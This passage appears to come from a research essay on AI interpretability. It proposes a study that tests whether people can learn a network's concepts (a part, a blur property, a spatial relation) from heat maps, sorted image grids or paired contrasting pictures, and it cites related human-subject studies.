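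This is strong evidence that people can understand a relation between parts when the display makes it visible. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the display, because the highlighted regions came from a discovery method whose concepts correlated only weakly with the network's output. Sixt and colleagues also named the attributes in their questions, so participants didn't have to work out that leg position was a possibility.

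A cleaner study would train a network to rely to a similar degree on three concepts: a part, such as a sticker; a property of the whole picture, such as blur; and a relation, such as a circle above a triangle. Researchers would then show each concept to one group of people as heat maps, to another as sorted grids of whole pictures, and to a third as pairs of pictures that differ only in that concept.

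Afterwards, participants would predict whether the concept is active in new pictures. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) also proposes this test for unfamiliar machine concepts. Some of the new pictures should contain the triangle above the circle, so that people can't succeed just by noticing the two shapes. Another group could practise with quizzes and feedback, since one viewing may not be enough to learn a strange concept.

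The study would also need a group that learns from examples alone, which the AlphaZero study lacked. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) included such a group. It tested whether machine-generated explanations could teach people a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and compared them with explanations written by experts. According to its subtitle, the machine-generated explanations were not yet sufficient.

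If people understood the relation from paired pictures but not from heat maps, the problem would be the heat maps. If they failed with every display, the researchers could tell them the rule in words and test them again. If they then succeeded, it would mean that people can use the concept but hadn't learned it from the displays. If they still failed, as they might with a blur too faint to see, the limit would more likely be human perception.
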